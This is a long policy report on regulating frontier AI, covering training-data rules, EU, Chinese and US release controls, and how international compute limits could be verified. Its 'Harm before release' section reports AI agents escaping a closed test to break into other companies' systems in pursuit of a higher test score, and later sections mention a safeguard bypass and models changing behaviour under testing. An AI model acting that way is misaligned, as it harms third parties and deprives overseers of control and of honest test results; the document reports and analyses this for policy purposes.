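Privacy law has at least caused delays. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI gave people more information and a way to object to the use of their data. Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts in 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator, then went ahead the following year after letting people opt out. A regulator could go further and order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app company that had built facial-recognition models from its users' pictures. A frontier developer would fear that penalty far more than a fine.

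Copyright law has mainly cost companies money. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, and its models stayed in service. In Europe, website owners can reserve their rights with a file that bars crawlers, and OpenAI says its crawler is designed to obey it. This opt-out gives publishers some bargaining power, but a company that pays for a licence can train as large a model as before.

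China regulates the content of training data most directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require lawful sources, respect for copyright and consent for the use of personal information. Under the accompanying technical standard, developers should sample each source and reject it if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political content. Developers report these checks when they register a public service, and hundreds of services have registered. The rules show that a government can make companies screen their data on a large scale, but Chinese developers have still stayed within a few months of the frontier.

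*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use the filters that remove dangerous biology from training data to suppress any information they dislike. Censorship can also spread to models in other countries without their developers' knowledge. Western models give censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available for training. An international data rule would need a narrow list of forbidden subjects and some way to stop governments from adding to it.

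### When models generate the training data

AI companies increasingly make their own training data, but data laws mostly assume that they collect it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text, images, audio and video produced by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some specialised models. It also hired professionals to create examples of their work. The summary does not give the share of training data that came from any of these sources, so an outsider cannot tell how much OpenAI still depends on human writing.

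Generating text takes less computation than training on it. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters could write 10 trillion tokens using 2 × 10²⁴ operations, 2% of a 10²⁶ training run. Much of that text might be repetitive or wrong, and developers would have to spend more to select the good parts. Still, a cap on human-written training data would probably restrain newcomers more than established companies, which already have models trained on such data that can generate more text.

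Some kinds of training have no dataset to inspect beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at practice tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another method, called on-policy distillation. The developers trained one model for ability and another for safety, then trained a third to imitate both. The third model generated its own answers during training, and the two teacher models corrected them. A regulator could examine the practice tasks, the teacher models and the scoring, but the text the model learns from would not exist until training was under way.

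Filtering a model's training data can also fail if the model is trained on the outputs of another model whose data wasn't filtered. Even harmless answers from a well-protected frontier model can restore much of a dangerous ability that an open-weight model lacks. A rule against dangerous data would therefore have to cover the models that generate new data, including those belonging to other companies. The EU already asks developers to name these models on its form. Regulators could also require a full record of which models were trained on the outputs of which others, and make developers test the models that generate the data as well as the data itself.

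Such a rule might steer development, for example by keeping virus design out of the practice tasks, but it would do much less to slow development. The abilities that most worry supporters of a pause, such as automating AI research, come from general skill in programming and reasoning. A regulator could not remove the relevant text without ruining the model for ordinary work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experiments on training data are expensive, slow and prone to error, so regulators would often have to guess which material matters. Restricting data is more promising for specialised biological models, as long as the missing data can come only from a laboratory.

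## Laws on release and use, and what they have caught so far

Rules on release and use apply when a company sells a model, opens it to the public or uses it to make a decision about somebody. They don't regulate data or training. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Their subjects range from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI, although the press calls all of them "AI legislation".

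The argument for regulating use is that the harm from a general-purpose model depends on how people use it. The same model can summarise a lease, turn down a job applicant or write a fraudulent email. A limit on training would affect all three uses, while a law on hiring would affect only the second. Existing regulators already know the uses in their own fields. A medical-device agency can judge a diagnostic tool, and a banking supervisor can recognise unfair lending. Regulating use also leaves researchers free to work as they like, which was LeCun's main concern in 2023. The approach works less well for abilities that belong to no one sector, such as automating AI research.

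### Europe's tiers of use

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by use. Besides setting some duties based on training compute, it sorts uses into tiers. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, stay legal, but the provider must manage the risks, keep records, allow human oversight and show before selling the system that it meets the requirements. A third tier requires only disclosure, so that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry no new duties.

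| Tier | Examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | February 2025 |
| Bans added in 2026 | Fake nude images of real people, child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Openness | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement | 2 December 2027, formerly 2 August 2026 |
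| High-risk products | Toys, medical devices | 2 August 2028, formerly 2 August 2027 |

The two later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. The law firm CMS explains that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause on regulation. The openness rules started on time, according to Reed Smith, another law firm. Generators of synthetic content already on sale had until 2 December to comply with the rules for such content, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

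The postponed tier best fits the argument for regulating use, but it has no enforcement record yet. Even after the deadline, it will mostly cover new products. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 can stay outside the rules until somebody significantly changes its design. The delay also shows a practical weakness of lasting rules, since officials have to finish the standards while companies keep changing the technology.

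### China's rules on public services

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service. If the service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the incident. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

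The technical standard behind the assessment requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

The tests mainly concern forbidden content, so a registered chatbot could still be good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese lab can therefore train a far more capable model and use it internally without registering it under these rules.

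### The American release controls of June 2026

The United States had no federal law on the release of frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order in response. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with the government.

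The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and the order cites none.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access within hours.

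The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. This suggests that the demonstration was harmless, but it doesn't rule out that a better bypass could have reached the hacking abilities Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Nobody had found such a bypass by the end of June.

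On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

Before that dispute was over, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer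 networks. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

A government can evidently stop a release within a day if the company is under its jurisdiction and runs the model on its own servers. It needs no inspectors, since any customer can see whether the service is still available. But the June order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and it cut off Americans in order to exclude foreigners. The government acted quickly partly by skipping steps. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

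### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls normally cover sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The June order depended on the further claim that a company exports a model whenever it lets a foreigner use the model, even though the user receives only answers, not the parameters.

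This reversed the department's earlier position. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. The letter also covered foreigners of every nationality, although the provision it relied on is about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia.

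Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order. Access to the model might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign company could ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the same regulations let companies share compiled software with foreigners in the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis "appears novel and uncertain".

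Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal framework at least plausible. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover instructions a model gives for a cyberattack. That argument supports controls on some answers better than it supports a ban on all foreign access. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

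### Licensing in practice

Critics with different politics concluded that the United States was licensing frontier models in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from a think tank that favours technological progress, called the supposedly voluntary programme an involuntary system of advance approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from a liberal think tank, argued that the executive order, the action against Anthropic and the government's approval of GPT-5.6's broad release together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one.

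The charge is literally true of Anthropic, which needed a licence to serve foreign customers. OpenAI agreed to a request, but it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Neither company had the usual protections of a licensing system, such as a published standard and a deadline for the decision. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the liberal think tank's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

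Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the government giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying a company when the president's family has invested in its competitor. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that this history makes it hard to tell whether the government acted out of concern for safety or hostility to the company.

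Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute and based on technical facts. OpenAI would accept mandatory federal testing of the most capable models but opposes any power to approve or block their release, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A legally enforced pause would require at least as strong a power as the one Anthropic supports.

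### Dividing development from deployment

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would put federal oversight of frontier models into law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would adopt most of the duties in California's SB 53 and add licensed outside auditors. The auditors would assess twice a year whether a large developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate. The current draft would not require companies to follow the auditors' advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

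In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to make or enforce laws that specifically regulate AI model development. They could still regulate how companies distribute, sell and use the models. American Action Forum, a think tank, says this would largely preserve state authority over deployment and consumer applications. The restriction is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

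Many laws cover both development and deployment. Suppose a state bans companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. This rule covers deployment, and a company could comply by filtering the chatbot's answers. If the state also requires the company to train the model not to give such answers, or to test it before release, a court might decide that the law regulates development and strike it down, even though both versions protect children from the same harm.

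The draft would most clearly override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Transformer reports that critics fear it would also remove some protections for children without replacing them, and that states could no longer strengthen their frontier laws if Congress did nothing more. Supporters such as the policy analyst Anton Leicht think the bargain is worthwhile because the federal government urgently needs to start building its own capacity to oversee AI. The draft soon had opponents in industry, civil society and the labour movement, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

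Under the bargain, states would keep their power over fraud, hiring and chatbots, but only Congress could make new rules specifically about training. People who fear the most capable models would therefore depend largely on the quality of the federal rules.

### Harm before release

Laws on release and use come too late for accidents in testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in that California's SB 53 did not cover. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the AI agents responsible had left a closed test environment and had also entered the systems of a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research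 prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself, and told law enforcement, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the models that OpenAI had released in stages at the government's request. The staged release limited which customers could use it but did not govern how OpenAI ran its own tests. The rules covered the prototype even less, because the executive order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, and a model that nobody plans to release has no such date. A developer may ask the government about a model still under development but doesn't have to.

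European law has a similar gap. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It exempts most research and testing before that point. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had set up a closed test and lost control of it. Criminal law also does little about such accidents. The executive order directs prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers, but American hacking law generally requires intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion. The affected companies could sue for damages, but only after the harm had occurred.

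OpenAI alone decided how to respond, and it went further than any of these laws required. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

Supporters of standing rules could answer that the incident calls for better laboratory safety rather than a halt. Governments let scientists study dangerous viruses in secure laboratories, and they could require AI companies to isolate their tests, monitor them continuously and report any escape at once. Such a rule would have applied to both models. It would still depend on the company noticing a problem, and in July one of the victims noticed before the company did.

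Ordinary internal use can go unnoticed as well. Transformer quotes policy commentator Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. A rule that delays only public release may lengthen such a period, giving the company more time as the only user of its best model.

The Great American AI Act would require large developers to explain how they decide on internal use, and would set up a confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks from it. Officials would learn more, but a report alone would not stop anything. The June order did restrict internal use at Anthropic, because it barred foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Two weeks later, the government exempted the foreign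 employees from the restriction on Mythos 5.

### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the parameters were on servers it controlled. If a model's weights are openly released, a government could fine the developer or order websites to remove the files, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on these models can work only at the right chokepoints.

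Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework does not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them, since it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. This limited what the June order could achieve. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was one of the models that reproduced the Fable 5 demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and anyone with a copy could keep using it while Fable 5 was unavailable.

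Release controls can still gain some time. Transformer reports that Neo Research, an AI safety group in Asia, judged the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Pro to be roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier in both general ability and cybersecurity risk. If that gap persists, holding back an American model keeps its abilities from the wider public for a few months at most. A 30-day head start would be a sixth to a third of that gap, which could be very useful to a bank or hospital that needs to fix its software before attackers have similar tools.

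The same head start helps much less against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in a month. A government that wanted to keep AI models from helping people build such weapons would have to stop developers in other countries from training or publishing models with that ability, and its own release laws cannot do that.

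## Technical studies of whether a rule can be checked across borders

A government that wants to stop developers abroad from training dangerous models needs an agreement and a way to know whether the other parties are keeping it. In Gan's model, governments pay for monitoring that has a certain chance of catching a cheat. Other researchers have tried to work out what the inspectors would do. Most start with a limit on training, because training requires specialised chips that somebody has to make, ship and install.

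Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed verification methods, assuming that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. They found that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but most of the less intrusive technology would take years to develop. A country that wants an agreement soon would therefore have to give foreigners more access than a later agreement would require.

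| Step | Available now | Still to develop | What the other side could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips | Company records | An international registry, under a year | Who owns how much computing power |
| Follow chips | Inspectors at chip factories | Chips that securely prove their location, at least two years | Production figures, rough locations |
| Visit data centres | Serial-number checks, cameras | Enough trained inspectors | Layout and security of the site |
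| Check workloads | Switching chips off, reading code and logs | Monitoring devices, one to several years | Training methods, customers' data |
| Interview staff | Ordinary interviews | Reliable lie detection, no date | Lawful research plans |
| Protect whistleblowers | Rewards, anonymous channels | Asylum agreements between governments | Whatever the person knows |
| Use national intelligence | Satellites, intercepted messages, agents | Ways to find small data centres, no date | How the accuser got its evidence |

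### Counting the chips

Each country would first list its AI chips, their owners and their locations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such self-reporting is not enough, so inspectors would compare the list with sales records and factory output. New chips would be the easiest to track, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines those plants need. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

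Plan A would make factories, buyers and data centres register and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this sort of regulation to the rules for eggs or milk, but inspectors checking a rule across borders might work for a rival power, which food inspectors usually don't.

Inspectors at the data centre would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today but labour-intensive. More thorough audits, in which inspectors take hardware samples apart and watch continuously for deception, are not yet feasible.

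Chips could also prove their location. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The check reveals very little about the owner. But anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would resist a government with physical access to them. They estimate that secure new chips would take at least two years to develop and more than another year to make up much of the world's stock. A tamper-proof enclosure fitted around existing chips might be ready a little sooner.

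### Finding out what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. The surest way to rule out training is to cut the chips' power and check that it stays off. For chips that stay in use, the operator would log every job, and inspectors would verify enough of the log to show that the chip time not accounted for was too little for a forbidden training run.

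The same inspection might be good enough to enforce a high limit on computation but useless for a low one. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the time of 10,000 H100 chips. The remaining 1% is equivalent to 100 chips running continuously. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, 100 chips would pass its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, but would need 32 years to reach 10²⁶.

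*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to verify the log without reading all of it. A device attached to every cable between the chips and the outside world computes a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but would change if anyone altered them. Later, an auditor picks some fingerprints and demands the data behind them. A separate computer can then repeat the declared job to check whether the result matches.

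It is hard to find a computer that both countries trust with the data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that needs no mutually trusted chips and keeps confidential data inside the building. In principle, engineers could build it from ordinary components and fit it to existing data centres, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure nobody had rewired it.

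A cruder method is to restrict communication between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is about 200 gigabytes, whereas a million tokens of conversation take up about two megabytes. Inspectors could therefore divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and only a slow one to the outside. Each group could still run models for customers but would contribute little to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising because it requires only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. Better methods of training across distant computers would make this restriction less effective, which is one reason the draft treaty bans research on them.

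In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that the hardware enforce the rule. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines export controls and chip registries with chips that stop after a fixed number of operations or need a licence to keep running. A regulator could halt training by withholding licences. They concede that the hardware isn't ready.

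Estimates of how long this would take are fairly optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology in Plan A is one to two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, predicts that countries will be able to check AI work in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80000_Hours, 2026), a summary of an interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the first hardware at less than $10 billion and the later cost at perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

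But the field is still very small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a hardware company's pilot on a single rack of chips. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open problems that include handling enough traffic and manufacturing enough devices. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre, which people could at least test by attacking it. The projected dates are guesses until skilled opponents have tried to defeat a full-sized system.

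Companies could avoid much of this engineering by publishing what they do. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the evaluator METR, describes how hard it is to inspect AI companies that don't. METR could ask only narrow questions whose relevance to the risk was obvious, and companies could redact their answers. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" If companies had to publish all their research, as under Plan A, outsiders could read it themselves. The writer admits that this would eliminate extremely valuable trade secrets and a large part of the American lead over China.

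### Chips that nobody declared

All these checks apply only to chips the inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals and concluded that enforcement would fail first on undeclared chips. Satellites can find a data centre by its cooling equipment, but smaller sites increasingly look like ordinary buildings. The training times below again use the draft treaty's chip speed.

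| Size in H100 chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant far too large for the building | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites with 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Their view rests on one study, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could keep even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret. The draft treaty's limit would then be extremely hard to enforce, since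 a cluster of just 1,000 chips could exceed it in under two weeks.

Sales records might help locate chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. It could name the buildings for only 15%, though it looked only for large sites. Plan A estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, assuming they also had the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That is reasonable, but nobody has tried it. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. A comment beneath it quotes the team's estimate that China could secretly obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the deal.

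Even 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If these were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

People are probably the best way to find a hidden site of that size, because someone has to build it, supply it with power and work there. The US securities regulator already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty's offer of asylum could also cover informants' families. Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. An official from the researcher's own country might attend to prevent abuse, but a frightened witness would then be less likely to talk. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, payments or messages, but they may be reluctant to share what they find, because evidence strong enough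 to convince other governments may also reveal how they got it.

### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, are the nearest thing to a working chip-tracking system. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how much these controls rely on paperwork. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users and others through server makers and distributors, and the distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia isn't responsible for a resale unless it knew that the buyer meant to divert the chips. The government's records mostly show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many should be in a particular building today, so even an honest inspection may not establish whether any are missing.

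Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they staged non-working replicas in place of servers they had already shipped, and that one of them impersonated a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald still rate visits as highly effective, but want inspectors to check that the machines run and verify their hosts' identities.

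Another proposal is to pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy. An owner keeping the chip in the wrong country would struggle to do this. Data centres already remove faulty chips from time to time, so taking one out would not be unusual. Location checks are closer to use. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for newer chips. The firmware would cost under $1 million and the network of servers at most $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. The checks don't work while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse, so someone could still divert it before its first use.

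Smuggling is poor evidence that a treaty would fail, because export controls operate without the receiving country's help. Under a treaty, China would declare its data centres and let inspectors in. But a government that cheated would have far greater resources than smugglers do, and could order its officials to lie. Treaty enforcement could also be underfunded. The administration requested $450 million for the American export control agency for 2027, to cover many technologies besides AI chips, and Avellar and Grunewald say even this would leave it short of resources.

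### Why ideas are harder to monitor than chips

A lasting limit on training would also need some control over research, since better methods let developers do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on research. Research is hard to control because ideas need no factory and can spread in conversation. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and the draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 of these chips without declaring them.

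Monitoring is possible mainly because good ideas have to work at scale, and many that succeed in a small experiment fail in a large one. A secret group would therefore eventually want a large cluster, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Inspectors could review the code of every big training run for methods that were unknown before the ban. Even if they missed the discovery itself, they could still stop anyone from using it on the world's largest computers.

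The number of people to watch is also manageable, probably in the tens of thousands. Scher expects criminal penalties and the loss of investment to cut research on frontier AI to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. Companies that still ran old models would have to accept auditors in their offices and automated review of their code. An AI reviewer could report that a program broke the rules without showing the program to a foreign inspector. Somebody would then have to make sure that the reviewer saw all the code and was not tricked.

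Human inspectors could spread the knowledge they are meant to contain. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader proposed permanently stationing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Someone replied that if a laboratory discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would learn of it and each could pursue it in secret.

A ban on AI research becomes harder to verify if AI systems can do the research. A secret project now needs human experts, who may talk, resign or move abroad. With AI systems doing the work, it would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and inspectors might have hardly anyone to interview. Governments could monitor these systems far more closely than they could decently monitor people, but only on chips they knew about. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest challenge for a research ban, and doesn't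 claim to know whether countries could verify such a ban. He also warns that governments could use some of the powers needed for verification to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research. That risk is high when governments search researchers' homes and monitor their computers, and low when they reward whistleblowers.

### What an inspector would have to see

The possible targets of a rule differ in how much a foreign government would have to take on trust.

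| Rule | What an inspector has to see | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt, with training clusters switched off | That the chips have no power | That there are no hidden chips |
| Halt on training, with old models still in use | What kind of work the chips are doing | The same, and that no training passes as customer service |
| Compute cap | The total operations in every run, including runs split between sites | The same, and that the count is complete |
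| Capability limit | The model, and proof that it is the one in use | That the tests reveal what it can do |
| Release rule | The product on sale | What the developer does in-house |
| Data rule | The training data, and proof that the model learned from nothing else | That the inspector can recognise dangerous data |

A rule on public release needs the least trust, since any foreign official can buy a subscription or download the model. But the rule doesn't cover unreleased models, which a rival government would worry about most.

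Capability limits require the most intrusive inspections. Before anyone uses its best model, the developer has to give inspectors some access to it and prove that it isn't showing them a weaker one. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that could run only code both countries had approved, without revealing either country's secrets to the other. Scher and Thiergart think minimal versions of this will be available soon but may not withstand a determined government. Even perfect security wouldn't help if the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as a trigger but would use them to adjust a compute cap, lowering it when a model reaches a known score with less computation than before.

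Views are mixed on whether rules about training data can be checked. The UN board lists the origin of training data among the things inspectors can check now or soon, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could help prove which data a developer used without exposing the model. Scher thinks the methods for linking a model to its data need more research. An inspector would also have to judge trillions of tokens, some written by other models, whereas checking a compute cap only requires adding up the compute used.

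### Is a pause harder to check than regulation?

Opponents of a pause often warn, as OpenAI's leaders did in 2023, that it would require global surveillance, and say that ordinary regulation would be easier to enforce. This is true of laws like California's, which need no foreign inspectors because they aren't meant to control what happens abroad. It is much less clear for an international system that allows some large training runs and forbids others. Such a system would have the same problem with hidden chips as a pause, and its inspectors would also have to examine every permitted run, learn a good deal about how it works, and decide whether it conceals something else. During a full halt, any large training run is a violation, and inspectors can have a cluster switched off if they can't tell what it is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider switching clusters off reliable even when all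 other monitoring fails.

A disadvantage of the halt is that it makes a hidden cluster more useful, because a secret project could catch up by continuing while known projects stood still. Under Plan A, known projects keep advancing for several years, and Kokotajlo argues that a secret one could not keep up. In one version of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while known projects have around 100 million for AI research alone, or 200 times as many.

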